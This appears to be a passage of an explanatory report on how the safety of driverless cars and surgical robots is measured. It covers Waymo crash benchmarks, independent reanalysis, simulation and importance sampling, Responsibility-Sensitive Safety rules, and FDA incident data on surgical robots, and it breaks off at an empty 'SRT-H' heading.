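A crash rate for sober drivers is hard to calculate reliably because, although police reports may record that a driver was drunk, nobody measures how many miles people drive while drunk. Waymo does assess its software against a model of an unimpaired driver who always watches the danger. Its researchers acknowledge in *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (2023) that no real driver can do this, because everyone sometimes looks away. To match Waymo's injury record, careful drivers would need a crash rate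 less than a fifth of the average.

Professional drivers may be a fairer comparison for a taxi service. Witherite Law Group cites a study that put Waymo's rate of serious or fatal crashes at 1.5 times that of New York City's for-hire drivers. This is hard to reconcile with Waymo's figure of three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles. If that were 1.5 times the New York rate, the city's for-hire drivers would have only one serious crash in about 136 million miles. That rate is less than one-thirteenth of the benchmark for Phoenix, the lowest of Waymo's five cities. The study probably counted serious crashes differently. Waymo says that no public data on taxi or ride-hailing drivers cover both crashes and mileage across a wide range of outcomes.

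Waymo can more easily answer the objection that ordinary traffic includes many old cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re has worked with Waymo on studies of liability claims, which people make against a driver or company they hold responsible for damage or injury. These claims are a closer measure of fault than crash counts. Using them also avoids having to decide which crashes people would have reported to the police, although people don't claim for every loss.

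The first Swiss Re study covered 3.8 million miles. It found 76% fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers and no bodily-injury claims. By the rule of three, however, the true injury rate could have been as high as 0.8 claims per million miles. The second study covered 25 million miles and compared Waymo with two groups of human-driven cars.

| Human-driven cars used as benchmark | Fewer property-damage claims for Waymo | Fewer bodily-injury claims for Waymo |
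|---|---|---|
| All cars | 88% | 92% |
| Model years 2018 to 2021 | 86% | 90% |

By these percentages, newer human-driven cars had about 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general. So the age of the cars explains only a small part of Waymo's advantage. People who drive newer cars may also differ from other drivers, and the Swiss Re studies were not independent of Waymo.

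### The independent reanalysis

Waymo accounts for unreported crashes by raising the count of human drivers' injury crashes to include those that police never heard about. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation that American insurers fund, instead removed driverless-car crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported.

Researchers collected crash reports from Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies for 2021 to 2024. After removing duplicates, they excluded about a quarter of the remaining reports because the automation was not engaged, the car was not on a public road or no real crash took place. This left 736 crashes. They judged from the damage, the injuries and the type of impact that only 22% of these would have reached the police. They included a crash in that 22% if an airbag deployed, but not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene.

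Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places. At the human rate, there would have been about 200 crashes over that distance. Allowing for random variation in Waymo's count, the approximate interval for the reduction is 59% to 75%. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%, and the rate of single-vehicle crashes was 85% lower.

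The researchers had to judge which crashes a person would report, and another team might judge differently. But the difference would disappear only if they had wrongly excluded about 136 driverless Waymo crashes. Their method may even put Waymo at a disadvantage, because drivers often fail to report crashes that a reasonable person would report.

The results by city were less consistent. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven relatively little. In Waymo's own injury figures, San Francisco was among the best cities. The two analyses cover different periods and outcomes, and Waymo's adjustment for dangerous neighbourhoods may also contribute to the difference. The reanalysis is therefore good independent support for the overall reduction, but weaker support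 for the city figures. Like every such study, it has to rely on Waymo's mileage data.

### Tesla, Chinese operators and missing mileage

No other company gives researchers the driverless mileage needed to repeat this analysis. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes, but not how far their cars have driven or whether a person was supervising. The insurance institute counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 89 for Waymo, including crashes of supervised cars, but it could not tell whose cars crashed more often. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that without mileage, researchers cannot compare companies or technologies.

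Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a Level 2 feature, so however many miles it covers, its crash record reflects the software and the supervising driver together. A good record might mean that the software rarely makes dangerous errors, or that drivers usually catch them. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that test cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as human drivers in San Francisco, but this is little evidence of how safe the same cars would be without a safety driver. Assessing Teslas without a supervising driver would require data from miles driven that way.

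The American reporting order does not cover the robotaxis that Baidu and other Chinese companies operate in China. To assess the safety of those fleets, an outside researcher would need their driverless mileage, a full record of their crashes and a benchmark for human drivers on the same Chinese streets. Waymo's benchmarks would be unsuitable because they differ greatly even between San Francisco and Phoenix. Waymo's record also does not show that another company's cars are safe, because those cars have different sensors and software.

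Even without mileage, researchers can use crash reports to compare the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* does this for all the companies that report to NHTSA, and its results for intersection and single-vehicle crashes are in the same direction as Waymo's. But the share of crashes of each type doesn't show how often they happen per mile. If half of a company's crashes are rear-end collisions, it may have unusually many rear-end collisions or, like Waymo, unusually few crashes of other types.

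The insurance institute wants NHTSA to make every company disclose its mileage and to record injuries on the scales that other federal crash databases use. Axios reports that Waymo supports better reporting requirements and that the industry's trade association has proposed a national data repository, but legislation has stalled in Congress.

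## Simulation, scenario tests and formal rules

A new driverless car has no driving record to compare with other drivers'. Before it carries passengers, its developers have to use tests on closed tracks and in simulators to estimate how often it will do harm, or prove that its driving rules cannot cause certain kinds of crash. With either method, they don't have to wait for deaths to occur over hundreds of millions of miles, but the results depend on assumptions about traffic and how other people drive.

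### Scenario tests

A scenario is a short piece of traffic, such as another car cutting in ahead, with speeds and distances that testers can vary. The United Nations' vehicle-rules forum has been developing a test method that relies on scenarios. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025) describe how to carry out such an assessment in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*.

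Some scenarios come from crash data, as did Volvo's 20 simulated variations of the Tempe crash. But crash records mostly show the mistakes of human drivers, so they contain few examples of errors that only a machine would make, such as mistaking a mirror for open road.

Traffic recordings also include uneventful driving, so analysts can count how often each situation arises. The simulations at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site, use data from intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit where sensors log the type, speed and direction of each road user, according to CCAT's *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* (2023).

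Experts add situations that the records may lack. The European Union's regulation on fully automated vehicles lists tests in which a car, motorcycle or bicycle cuts in at various distances and speeds, including some in which a collision is unavoidable. In another test, an initially hidden pedestrian crosses the automated vehicle's path in a parking facility. Such a list does not include how often these situations occur.

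To calculate an expected crash rate from test results, assessors also need to know how often each scenario occurs. They multiply each scenario's frequency by the probability that the car crashes in it, then add the results for all scenarios.

| Scenario | Encounters per million miles | Crashes per encounter | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car cuts in closely | 500 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 |
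| A pedestrian steps out from behind a van | 20 | 1 in 50 | 0.4 |
| An oncoming car is in the wrong lane | 0.5 | 1 in 5 | 0.1 |
| Total | | | 1.0 |

If testers ran each scenario 1,000 times, the car would crash in about 221 of the 3,000 tests. About 200 of those crashes would involve the oncoming car. A developer who solved that problem could report 90% fewer failures, even though the crash rate on the road would fall by only 10%.

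Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driving-technology company Mobileye, raised a different objection in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They warned that developers might tune a car to pass the listed scenarios, and that passing them is weak evidence of how the car would handle similar ones. An assessor can reduce the risk of tuning by choosing some of the tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the European Commission has proposed that assessors applying the UN rules choose tests based on the car's operational design domain and the developer's safety claims.

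The second is harder to deal with. The UN's draft method, which DGITM's *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (2023) quotes, measures a catalogue's coverage as the number of cases considered divided by the total number of cases. Nobody knows that total, because some hazardous scenarios are unknown.

### Importance sampling

Even within one scenario, most variations are harmless, so a simulator that faithfully reproduces ordinary traffic will spend nearly all its time on drives in which nothing dangerous happens. Importance sampling is a statistical method that makes dangerous events more common in the test than on the road, then corrects the results for this.

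Suppose the car ahead brakes violently in one drive out of 10,000, and the driverless car hits it in one out of 100 such cases but never crashes otherwise. The true crash rate is 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one in a million drives, so a tester would need about 50 million ordinary drives to see 50 crashes.

The tester instead makes the car ahead brake violently in half of 10,000 drives, and the driverless car crashes about 50 times. Violent braking was 5,000 times as common in the test as on the road, so each crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash. The estimated crash rate is 50 × 1/5,000 ÷ 10,000, which is again one in a million, but the test needed only a five-thousandth as many drives.

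In general, the estimate after n simulated drives is

P(crash) ≈ (1/n) × Σ cᵢ × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Here xᵢ is everything the other road users did on drive i, and cᵢ is 1 if the car crashed and 0 if it did not. P(xᵢ) is the probability of that behaviour in real traffic, and q(xᵢ) is its probability in the test. The ratio P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) is the weight of drive i.

The estimate is correct on average as long as every event that could lead to a crash has some chance of occurring in the test. But an individual test can still be badly wrong. Suppose the car also has an unsuspected fault that makes it crash in one of every two million drives that involve no violent braking, so that the true rate is 1.5 crashes per million. The test includes only 5,000 such drives, so it has a 399 in 400 chance of missing the fault and producing an estimate of about one crash per million. In the remaining case, the single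 extra crash has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to about 201 per million. The average over many tests would be 1.5 per million, but almost every test would give an estimate that is too low.

### Training the traffic to be dangerous

Real traffic is harder to reweight than a single braking car, because every vehicle nearby makes decisions all the time. The weight of a drive is the product of the ratios for all these decisions. If a tester alters 100 decisions, the weight is about 1/38,000 when each ratio is 0.9 and nearly 14,000 when each is 1.1. A few drives with very large weights then dominate the result.

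In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues simulated drivers who behave normally except at selected moments, when one of them may make a dangerous move. A neural network selects those moments and sets the probability of the move. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, but crashes were so rare that almost none of the training data was useful. They therefore deleted the moments without danger, which removed 99.3% of the time steps in one experiment, and the network could then learn from the rest.

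They compared how many drives each method needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
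| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

The claimed speed-up of up to a hundred thousand times comes from the two track tests, in which a real Lincoln drove on an empty track and reacted to virtual vehicles. The figure was not checked by driving the car round a track 25 million times.

In the highway simulation, the trained traffic raised the raw crash rate about 20,000-fold, from 1.58 in 10 million drives to 3.21 in 1,000. Some 9,400 drives would have been enough if every crash had carried the same weight, but the reweighting gave crashes different weights, so the method needed 91,000, nearly ten times as many.

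On that highway, Feng and colleagues could check the result against 234 million ordinary simulated drives, and both the crash rate and the mix of crash types matched. This is good evidence that the method reproduces the simulator's results with far less computing. The track results deserve more caution, because 156 drives would probably miss a kind of crash that the trained traffic seldom provokes, and the calculated margin of error would not account for the omission.

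The comparison also does not test the simulator against real driving. Feng and colleagues based the ordinary traffic on recordings of real drivers but varied only the other vehicles and the road layout. They left out the weather and assumed that any lane change by another vehicle takes one second.

Researchers have continued to work on the shortage of informative data. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) proposes guiding a learning program with a "risk field", so that the program gets frequent, interpretable signals about danger instead of waiting for a crash.

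Learned world models could also serve as simulators. These are neural networks trained on recordings to predict how a scene will continue, sometimes including what the car's cameras will see. Predicted camera views could help in testing end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision-making, because a tester cannot just give such a system a list of nearby objects. The risk-field paper cites promising results for world models in highway driving, but a model that helps a car drive well may still predict crashes at the wrong rate. If a world model also cannot supply the probabilities P and q for the scenes it generates, a tester can use it to find failures but cannot reweight them to estimate a rate.

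### Near misses and extreme value theory

Studying near misses is another way to learn from less driving, since they are much more common than crashes. The usual measure is time to collision, which is the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car that is 20 metres behind another and approaching at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 2 seconds. The measure misses some obvious dangers, such as a car following 5 metres behind another at the same speed on a motorway, which has no time to collision because the gap isn't closing. Analysts therefore also use the gap itself or the post-encroachment time, which is the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it.

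GlobalAutoRegs summarises a test of such measures that the European Commission presented to UN experts in October 2026. The test used American driving recordings that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. A measure's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The following gap scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832.

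These scores are respectable, but they aren't enough to convert a count of near misses into a crash rate. A measure with similar scores might flag 80% of the stretches of driving that end in a crash and 20% of those that don't. If one stretch in 100,000 ended in a crash, only about one in 25,000 flagged stretches would.

Extreme value theory offers a way to extrapolate. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of smaller ones. An analyst of traffic chooses a threshold, such as a time to collision of 2 seconds, and looks at how far below it the closest encounters fall. For a high enough threshold, the probability that an encounter goes more than y seconds below it is approximately

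(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ describes how widely the near misses are spread, and the shape ξ describes how quickly they become rarer as they get more extreme. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). A crash is an encounter that goes the full 2 seconds below the threshold.

Suppose a car has 1,000 encounters below 2 seconds per million miles, and σ is 0.25. If ξ is zero, the predicted rate is 1,000 × e^(−8), or 0.34 crashes per million miles. The rate rises to 2.8 if ξ is 0.1 and falls to 0.0001, or one crash in 10 billion miles, if ξ is −0.1. An analyst with a modest number of near misses might be unable to tell which of these three values of ξ is right, even though the highest predicted rate is more than 20,000 times the lowest.

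The extrapolation also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubted that this holds in rare, difficult cases. A car that sometimes fails to detect a pedestrian may hit one at full speed without ever having had a near miss, because it stops in good time whenever it does detect people. Any near misses it had would come from a different process and would be of little use for predicting its crashes.

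The Commission's test shows that the measures can distinguish crashes from normal driving, but not that they can predict how many crashes a car will have. A large operator such as Waymo could test their predictions directly by extrapolating from the near misses in one 50-million-mile quarter and comparing the result with the injury crashes in the next.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted to avoid most of this estimation. They thought society would demand that driverless cars cause no more than one death in a billion hours of driving. They estimated that demonstrating this would take about 30 billion miles. Their alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is a set of mathematical driving rules. A car that obeys them should never cause a crash, provided certain assumptions hold.

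The rules formalise five pieces of common sense: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on the right of way, be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another. For the first, RSS defines a safe following distance by imagining the worst. The car in front brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind accelerates until it reacts and then brakes only moderately. The smallest safe gap is

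d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B,

or zero if this is negative. The speeds of the rear and front cars are vᵣ and v_f, and ρ is the rear car's response time. Its greatest acceleration during that time is a, and b is the least braking it will then apply. B is the hardest braking expected of the front car.

For example, suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph). The rear car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during its half-second response time, then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it responds and 44.1 metres while braking, and the front car stops in 25 metres. The safe gap is 10.25 + 44.1 − 25, or about 29 metres. A response time of one second would raise it to 44 metres.

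The proof works by induction. The rear car starts at a safe distance. If the gap shrinks to the minimum, the rear car must respond as the formula assumes, which guarantees that it can stop without touching the car in front. It brakes until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Each dangerous episode therefore ends without a crash, and the same argument applies to the next one. When several cars are nearby, the computer works out the acceleration limit that each one imposes and obeys the strictest.

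The guarantee holds only if other drivers behave as assumed. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, it stops 5 metres sooner. In the worst case, the rear car then hits it at about 7 metres per second, or 16 mph, without having broken any rule. Assuming a larger B makes this less likely but requires longer gaps. At the extreme, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary and keep 54 metres away, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered unworkable in normal traffic. They wanted regulators to choose the values. To choose B, a regulator needs to know how often real drivers brake harder than that, which requires the statistics that the proof was meant to replace.

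A car that follows the RSS rules perfectly can still be in a crash. If it is boxed in on a motorway, for example, it cannot avoid a neighbouring car that swerves into it. RSS guarantees only that the car will not be to blame. There would be no crashes if all road users followed the rules and the assumptions held, but driverless cars will share the road with people who don't follow them, so an estimate of harm has to include the crashes that other people cause.

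The proof also assumes that the car's measurements are accurate. In Tempe, the sensors detected Herzberg, but the software misjudged her movement. A formula that used the software's estimate of her speed would probably have classified the situation as safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognised that sensing needs separate evidence. They proposed at least two independent sensing systems and argued that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate them.

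That figure is plausible only if the systems fail independently. If they do, two systems that each miss something dangerous in one hour out of 32,000 would both do so in the same hour about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, roughly 95,000 hours without a failure would support the rate for each system. But a person in dark clothing at night may be difficult for both systems to detect, just as a hard input could make separately written programs fail. If the second system fails in even one of every 100 hours in which the first does, both fail together once in 3.2 million hours, which is more than 300 times the target rate.

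*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) pointed out that the original RSS rules were written as equations of motion and not in formal logic, so nobody could derive their logical consequences. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) verified part of RSS with KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about moving systems. It proved that there would be no collisions along the lane and converted the model into code in a way that preserved the proof. This protects against mistakes in the derivation and the programming, but doesn't show that the assumptions about drivers and sensors are true.

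Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes RSS more as a way to break safety down into conditions that someone can check than as a way to drive safely. This seems to be its main strength, because a developer can program a car to keep the RSS gap and an assessor can check whether it does, even if neither can prove that the car is safe.

### Showing that a simulator matches reality

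Scenario tests and importance sampling are useful only if the simulated car crashes when the real one would. To check this, engineers run the same scenario in the simulator and on a track and compare the results. Suppose a real car stops on average 2 metres short of a dummy pedestrian, while the simulated car stops 2.6 metres short. The engineers might trace most of the difference to the grip of the simulated tyres and correct it, reducing the difference to 0.2 metres. They could then count any simulated stop within 0.2 metres of a pedestrian as a collision.

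The EU regulation requires this kind of work. Manufacturers must show that the simulator's code is free of numerical and logical flaws, identify the inputs that affect the results most, and compare simulated measurements with real ones, such as how often a sensor detects an object or when the brakes engage. They must then calculate how uncertainties in the data and the model affect the result, and add safety margins where necessary. The assessment ends with a statement of the conditions in which the simulator may be used as evidence. The authorities may also run their own physical tests.

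The new UN regulation also requires virtual tools to meet strict credibility criteria, UN News reported. Its draft required manufacturers to document a simulator's limitations, assumptions and numerical errors, and to explain any mismatch with real tests, according to rFpro's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, a blog post from a company that sells simulation software. A guidance document will explain what evidence to provide. UN delegates could adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The experts who drafted the part on testing left out advice on how to judge which scenarios are critical because they could not reach consensus on any option, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). This leaves manufacturers with the UN's more general guidelines of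 2024.

ISO (2026) has published a separate scheme for qualifying virtual test environments, which covers open-loop and closed-loop tests. In an open-loop test, the other vehicles replay a recording regardless of what the tested car does. If the tested car brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the vehicle behind may drive through it. In a closed-loop test, the other vehicles react, which is more realistic but requires a model of how people respond to a driverless car.

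That model is difficult to validate once and for all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagined a simulator that predicts the crash rate of one version of the driving software almost perfectly. The developers then release a new version, which once in 100 million times does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulated drivers have not been tested against this behaviour, so they may not react as people would, in which case the simulator will miss the crash. The researchers concluded that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving software itself.

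This argument is persuasive for failure rates as low as one in a billion. It is weaker for common situations, where engineers can compare each new version with track tests and the first few million miles on the road. A simulator can also be useful when its estimated failure rates are wrong, because the dangerous errors it reveals may still be real.

### Errors in the scenario weights

A simulator could reproduce every scenario perfectly and still give the wrong crash rate, because the rate also depends on how often each scenario occurs. In importance sampling, P represents this frequency. If violent braking is twice as common as the tester believes, every crash in the example gets half the weight it should, so the estimate is half the true rate.

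Frequencies are most uncertain for rare scenarios, which are often the dangerous ones. In the invented table, a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 20 times per million miles. Suppose the analysts got this figure from three such events in 150,000 recorded miles. With so few events, the true frequency could plausibly be from 4 to 58 per million miles. The car's total crash rate could then be from about 0.7 to 1.8 per million miles, even if every other number in the table were exact.

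Hospitals could estimate some of the weights for a surgical robot from their records, which may show how often patients have heavy scarring or unusually placed blood vessels. The weights for an autonomous weapon are much harder to estimate, because nobody can record the traffic of a future war and an enemy who learns which situations confuse the weapon may create them on purpose. Developers can still estimate how often the weapon misidentifies a bus in a given scene, but they may have little basis for saying how often it will encounter such a scene.

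For the driverless car, running the pedestrian scenario another million times would give a precise estimate of the probability of a crash in each encounter, but only more recorded traffic could narrow the range of 4 to 58 encounters.

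## Surgical robots and incident reports

Surgical robots have operated on millions of patients, so assessors can study real operations instead of relying on simulators. The records of these operations are harder to interpret than those of driverless cars because the surgeon and the robot share control, the patient is usually already ill, and surgery itself causes injury. If a patient bleeds heavily afterwards, the cause could be the disease, a decision by the surgeon, a fault in the robot or the ordinary risk of the operation.

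### Malfunctions, complications and harm from the robot

A malfunction is a failure of the robot or its instruments, whether or not it affects the patient. A complication is a bad medical outcome of a robotic operation, whatever its cause. Harm from the robot is an injury that the robot caused or helped to cause.

*Exploring robotic total hysterectomies*, a study of 295 womb removals with a robot called Senhance, gives figures for all three. The robot malfunctioned in 3.4% of the operations. Six patients (2%) had complications, including two haemorrhages and a urinary tract infection. The investigators thought the robot had probably caused one of the six, a bladder injury. That puts the rate of harm from the robot at about 0.3%, but because it is based on a single case, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 12,000 operations to one in 53.

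A robot can also injure a patient without malfunctioning. Many robots give the surgeon no sense of touch, and *Robotic surgery for rectal cancer in 2026* warns that a surgeon may therefore press too hard and damage tissue.

Many malfunctions of surgical robots harm nobody. *Comparative outcomes of Hugo RAS and Versius surgical systems versus da Vinci* cites a study in which the newer Hugo robot had technical failures in 14% of operations, compared with 0.5% for da Vinci, the most widely used surgical robot. The review found no reports that Hugo's malfunctions had harmed patients, although studies of this size could easily miss a rare injury.

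*Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system* (Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani, 2025) pooled 25 studies covering 3.3 million procedures. The robot malfunctioned in 1.0% of procedures. In 0.09%, a malfunction forced the surgeon to switch to another technique, and in 0.01%, a malfunction injured the patient. The injury rate comes closest to measuring harm from the robot, but it excludes injuries the robot caused while working properly.

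### American incident reports from 2000 to 2013

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of incidents with medical devices in a public database called MAUDE. For *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues used a language-processing program to extract the reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. They found 10,624 reports, including 144 of deaths, 1,391 of injuries and 8,061 of malfunctions. American surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic procedures in that time, or roughly 600 reports for every 100,000 procedures. Injuries and deaths together stayed at about 83 per 100,000 procedures from 2007 to 2013.

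The program also sorted the malfunctions by type. Some reports describe more than one.

| Malfunction | Reports | Reported as injuries | Reported as deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnt or broken pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 |
| Electrical arcing or a damaged tip cover | 1,111 | 193 | 0 |
| Instrument moved without a command or did not respond | 1,078 | 52 | 2 |
| System error | 536 | 23 | 1 |
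| Lost or blurred video | 275 | 18 | 0 |
| Other, such as broken cables | 5,092 | 55 | 1 |

The third row includes the hazard of the invented robot arm, which moves without a command. The row has one report for about every 1,600 procedures, and 5% of these reports involved an injury or death. Multiplying the two rates, as makers of medical devices do under ISO 14971, gives one reported injury or death in about 32,000 procedures. The true rate could be higher because hospitals and manufacturers don't report every incident. But the row also covers instruments that failed to work, so the rate for uncommanded movement alone could be lower.

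System errors injured few people but often interrupted operations. The robot's safety checks raise these errors when they detect a fault, and in 62% of the reports the surgical team had to finish the operation another way. These errors are safer than uncommanded movements, although changing technique partway through an operation has its own risks.

Only 5 of the 144 deaths appear in reports that the program classified as malfunctions. Alemzadeh and colleagues also read 86 death reports from before 2013. The reporters attributed 43 of these deaths to the inherent risks of surgery, 10 to the patient's medical history and 6 to mistakes by the surgical team. The other 27 reports gave too little information to identify a cause.

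Robotic operations on the heart, chest, head and neck had 52.2 reported deaths per 100,000 procedures, nine times the rate for gynaecology, urology and general surgery. The rate of injuries was only about 1.3 times as high. Such a large gap in death rates would be surprising if the robot were the main cause of death. Alemzadeh and colleagues suggest that the gap arose because these operations were more complex and surgeons in these fields had less experience with robots.

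Even a single incident can be hard to attribute to either the surgeon or the robot. In one heart or chest operation, an electronic part failed and the robot stopped with an error that the team could not clear. The surgeon chose to work the camera by hand rather than switch to another technique. The operation ran very long, the gas that keeps the body cavity open escaped, and the patient was injured. Better hardware, better training or a different decision might have prevented the injury.

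### More recent reports

Hsieh and Huang (2025), in *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery*, analysed 66,651 reports from January 2015 to June 2025. They estimated that surgeons performed 15.9 million da Vinci operations in this period. That is 420 reports per 100,000 operations, including 55.2 of injuries and 3.1 of deaths.

Injuries and deaths together come to 58 per 100,000 operations, about 30% below the earlier rate of 83. The two studies probably counted different operations, so the drop does not show that the robots became safer. Alemzadeh and colleagues counted only American procedures. The newer total averages 1.5 million operations a year, which is plausible only as a worldwide figure, since surgeons used two da Vinci models in 1.84 million operations worldwide in 2022. If hospitals abroad report fewer incidents to the FDA, including their operations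 lowers the rate even if safety has not changed.

Hsieh and Huang also compared models and found that the da Vinci SP, which works through a single incision, had about 30 times as many reported injuries per operation as the X and Xi, and six times as many reported deaths. A gap this large deserves investigation, but surgeons may use the SP for different operations, or report its problems more readily because it is less familiar.

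The kinds of failure also depend on the machine. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) found that hardware failure during the operation made up 56% of reported events with hip-replacement robots.

### Missing and unreliable reports

The FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience* page warns that the reports alone cannot establish how often an event occurs, whether its rate has changed or how two devices compare. One reason is that many incidents never reach the database. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain incidents, but reporting is voluntary for individual doctors and patients. About 98% of the reports that Alemzadeh and colleagues found came from manufacturers and distributors, who may not hear of every problem. In surveys pooled by *A systematic review and meta-analysis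 of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey*, about 45% of health professionals had encountered an incident with a medical device, but only 17% had reported one.

Pham (2025), in *AUA 2025*, describes a study by Paciotti that used the manufacturer's own records of the 1.84 million operations with the da Vinci X and Xi in 2022. Surgeons abandoned 0.07% of them and switched to another technique in 0.05%, a total of 120 per 100,000. Hsieh and Huang's total for the same two outcomes is a fifth of that, 24 per 100,000. Under-reporting probably explains much of the gap, although the studies cover different periods and may define an abandoned operation differently.

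Reports can also arrive late. Manufacturers have 30 days to report an incident once they learn of it. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes an analysis of 4.4 million reports on all kinds of device. Manufacturers filed 71% of the reports on time. They filed 9% over six months after learning of the incident, and almost one report in six had a missing or invalid date. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, so these percentages may not apply to surgical robots.

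The number of reports may also rise without any change in the number of incidents. In 2013 the FDA received 938 injury reports about surgical robots, two thirds of the total for all 14 years. Publicity about the safety of robotic surgery probably contributed, and the manufacturer had changed its reporting practices the year before.

An incident can enter the database without anyone verifying its cause. According to *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device*, the manufacturer had evaluated the device in only 37% of all reports from 2015 to 2019. A report that a patient died during robotic surgery may therefore show little more than that a robot was used.

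Finally, the database does not record how many operations went well, so researchers have to find the number of procedures elsewhere, often in the manufacturer's reports to investors. *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia*, a study of joint-replacement robots, found procedure counts for only two financial years, although the incident reports spanned 14 years. Incident reports are still useful for showing what can go wrong. A few reports of arcing instruments can prompt a manufacturer to redesign the insulation, even if nobody knows exactly how often arcing happens.

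### Randomized trials

Comparing complication rates after robotic and conventional surgery can also mislead, because surgeons may choose the robot for healthier patients or easier operations. A randomized trial assigns patients to robotic or conventional surgery by chance, so the two groups should be similar apart from the treatment. If their complication rates differ by a large enough amount, the technique is probably the reason. Researchers can reach this conclusion without deciding whether the robot or the disease caused each complication.

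The difficulty is that trials need many patients to detect small differences. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between complication rates p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients. If robotic surgery reduced complications from 10% to 8%, a trial would need about 3,200 patients in each group. Suppose instead that its only effect was to add the one injury in 10,000 that Paciotti and colleagues attribute to malfunctions, which would raise the rate from 10% to 10.01%. Each group would then need about 141 million patients.

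A trial is a good way to find out whether patients do better with robotic surgery overall, but it is likely to miss a rare defect. Its result also depends on how experienced the surgeons are with the robot. The same robot may compare badly with conventional surgery while surgeons are learning to use it, and well a few years later.

### Autonomy in approved robots

Most of this evidence concerns robots that the surgeon controls throughout. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) identified 49 surgical robots in 37,981 FDA records from 2015 to 2023. Its autonomy scale starts at Level 1, which includes robots that only follow the surgeon's hands.

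| Level | What the robot does | Robots | Robots with clinical test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Works under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 | 13 |
| 2 | Carries out preprogrammed actions for a specific task | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | Generates a plan for the individual patient | 3 | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | Works with high or full autonomy | 0 | 0 |

The three robots at Level 3 mill bone for joint replacements, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. Software for the bone-milling robot, TSolution One, designs a plan from the patient's anatomy. The robot then cuts the bone by itself while the surgeon watches.

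These levels are uncertain. *Surgery 4.0* (2026), for example, places autonomous bone milling at Level 4, along with laser eye surgery. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes a technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission that instead assesses how far a machine performs each of four functions: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and executing it. In bone milling, the software generates the plan and the robot executes it, while the surgeon approves the plan and monitors the cutting. This description is more useful to an assessor than either level because it shows which mistakes the surgeon has a chance to catch.

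### SRT-H

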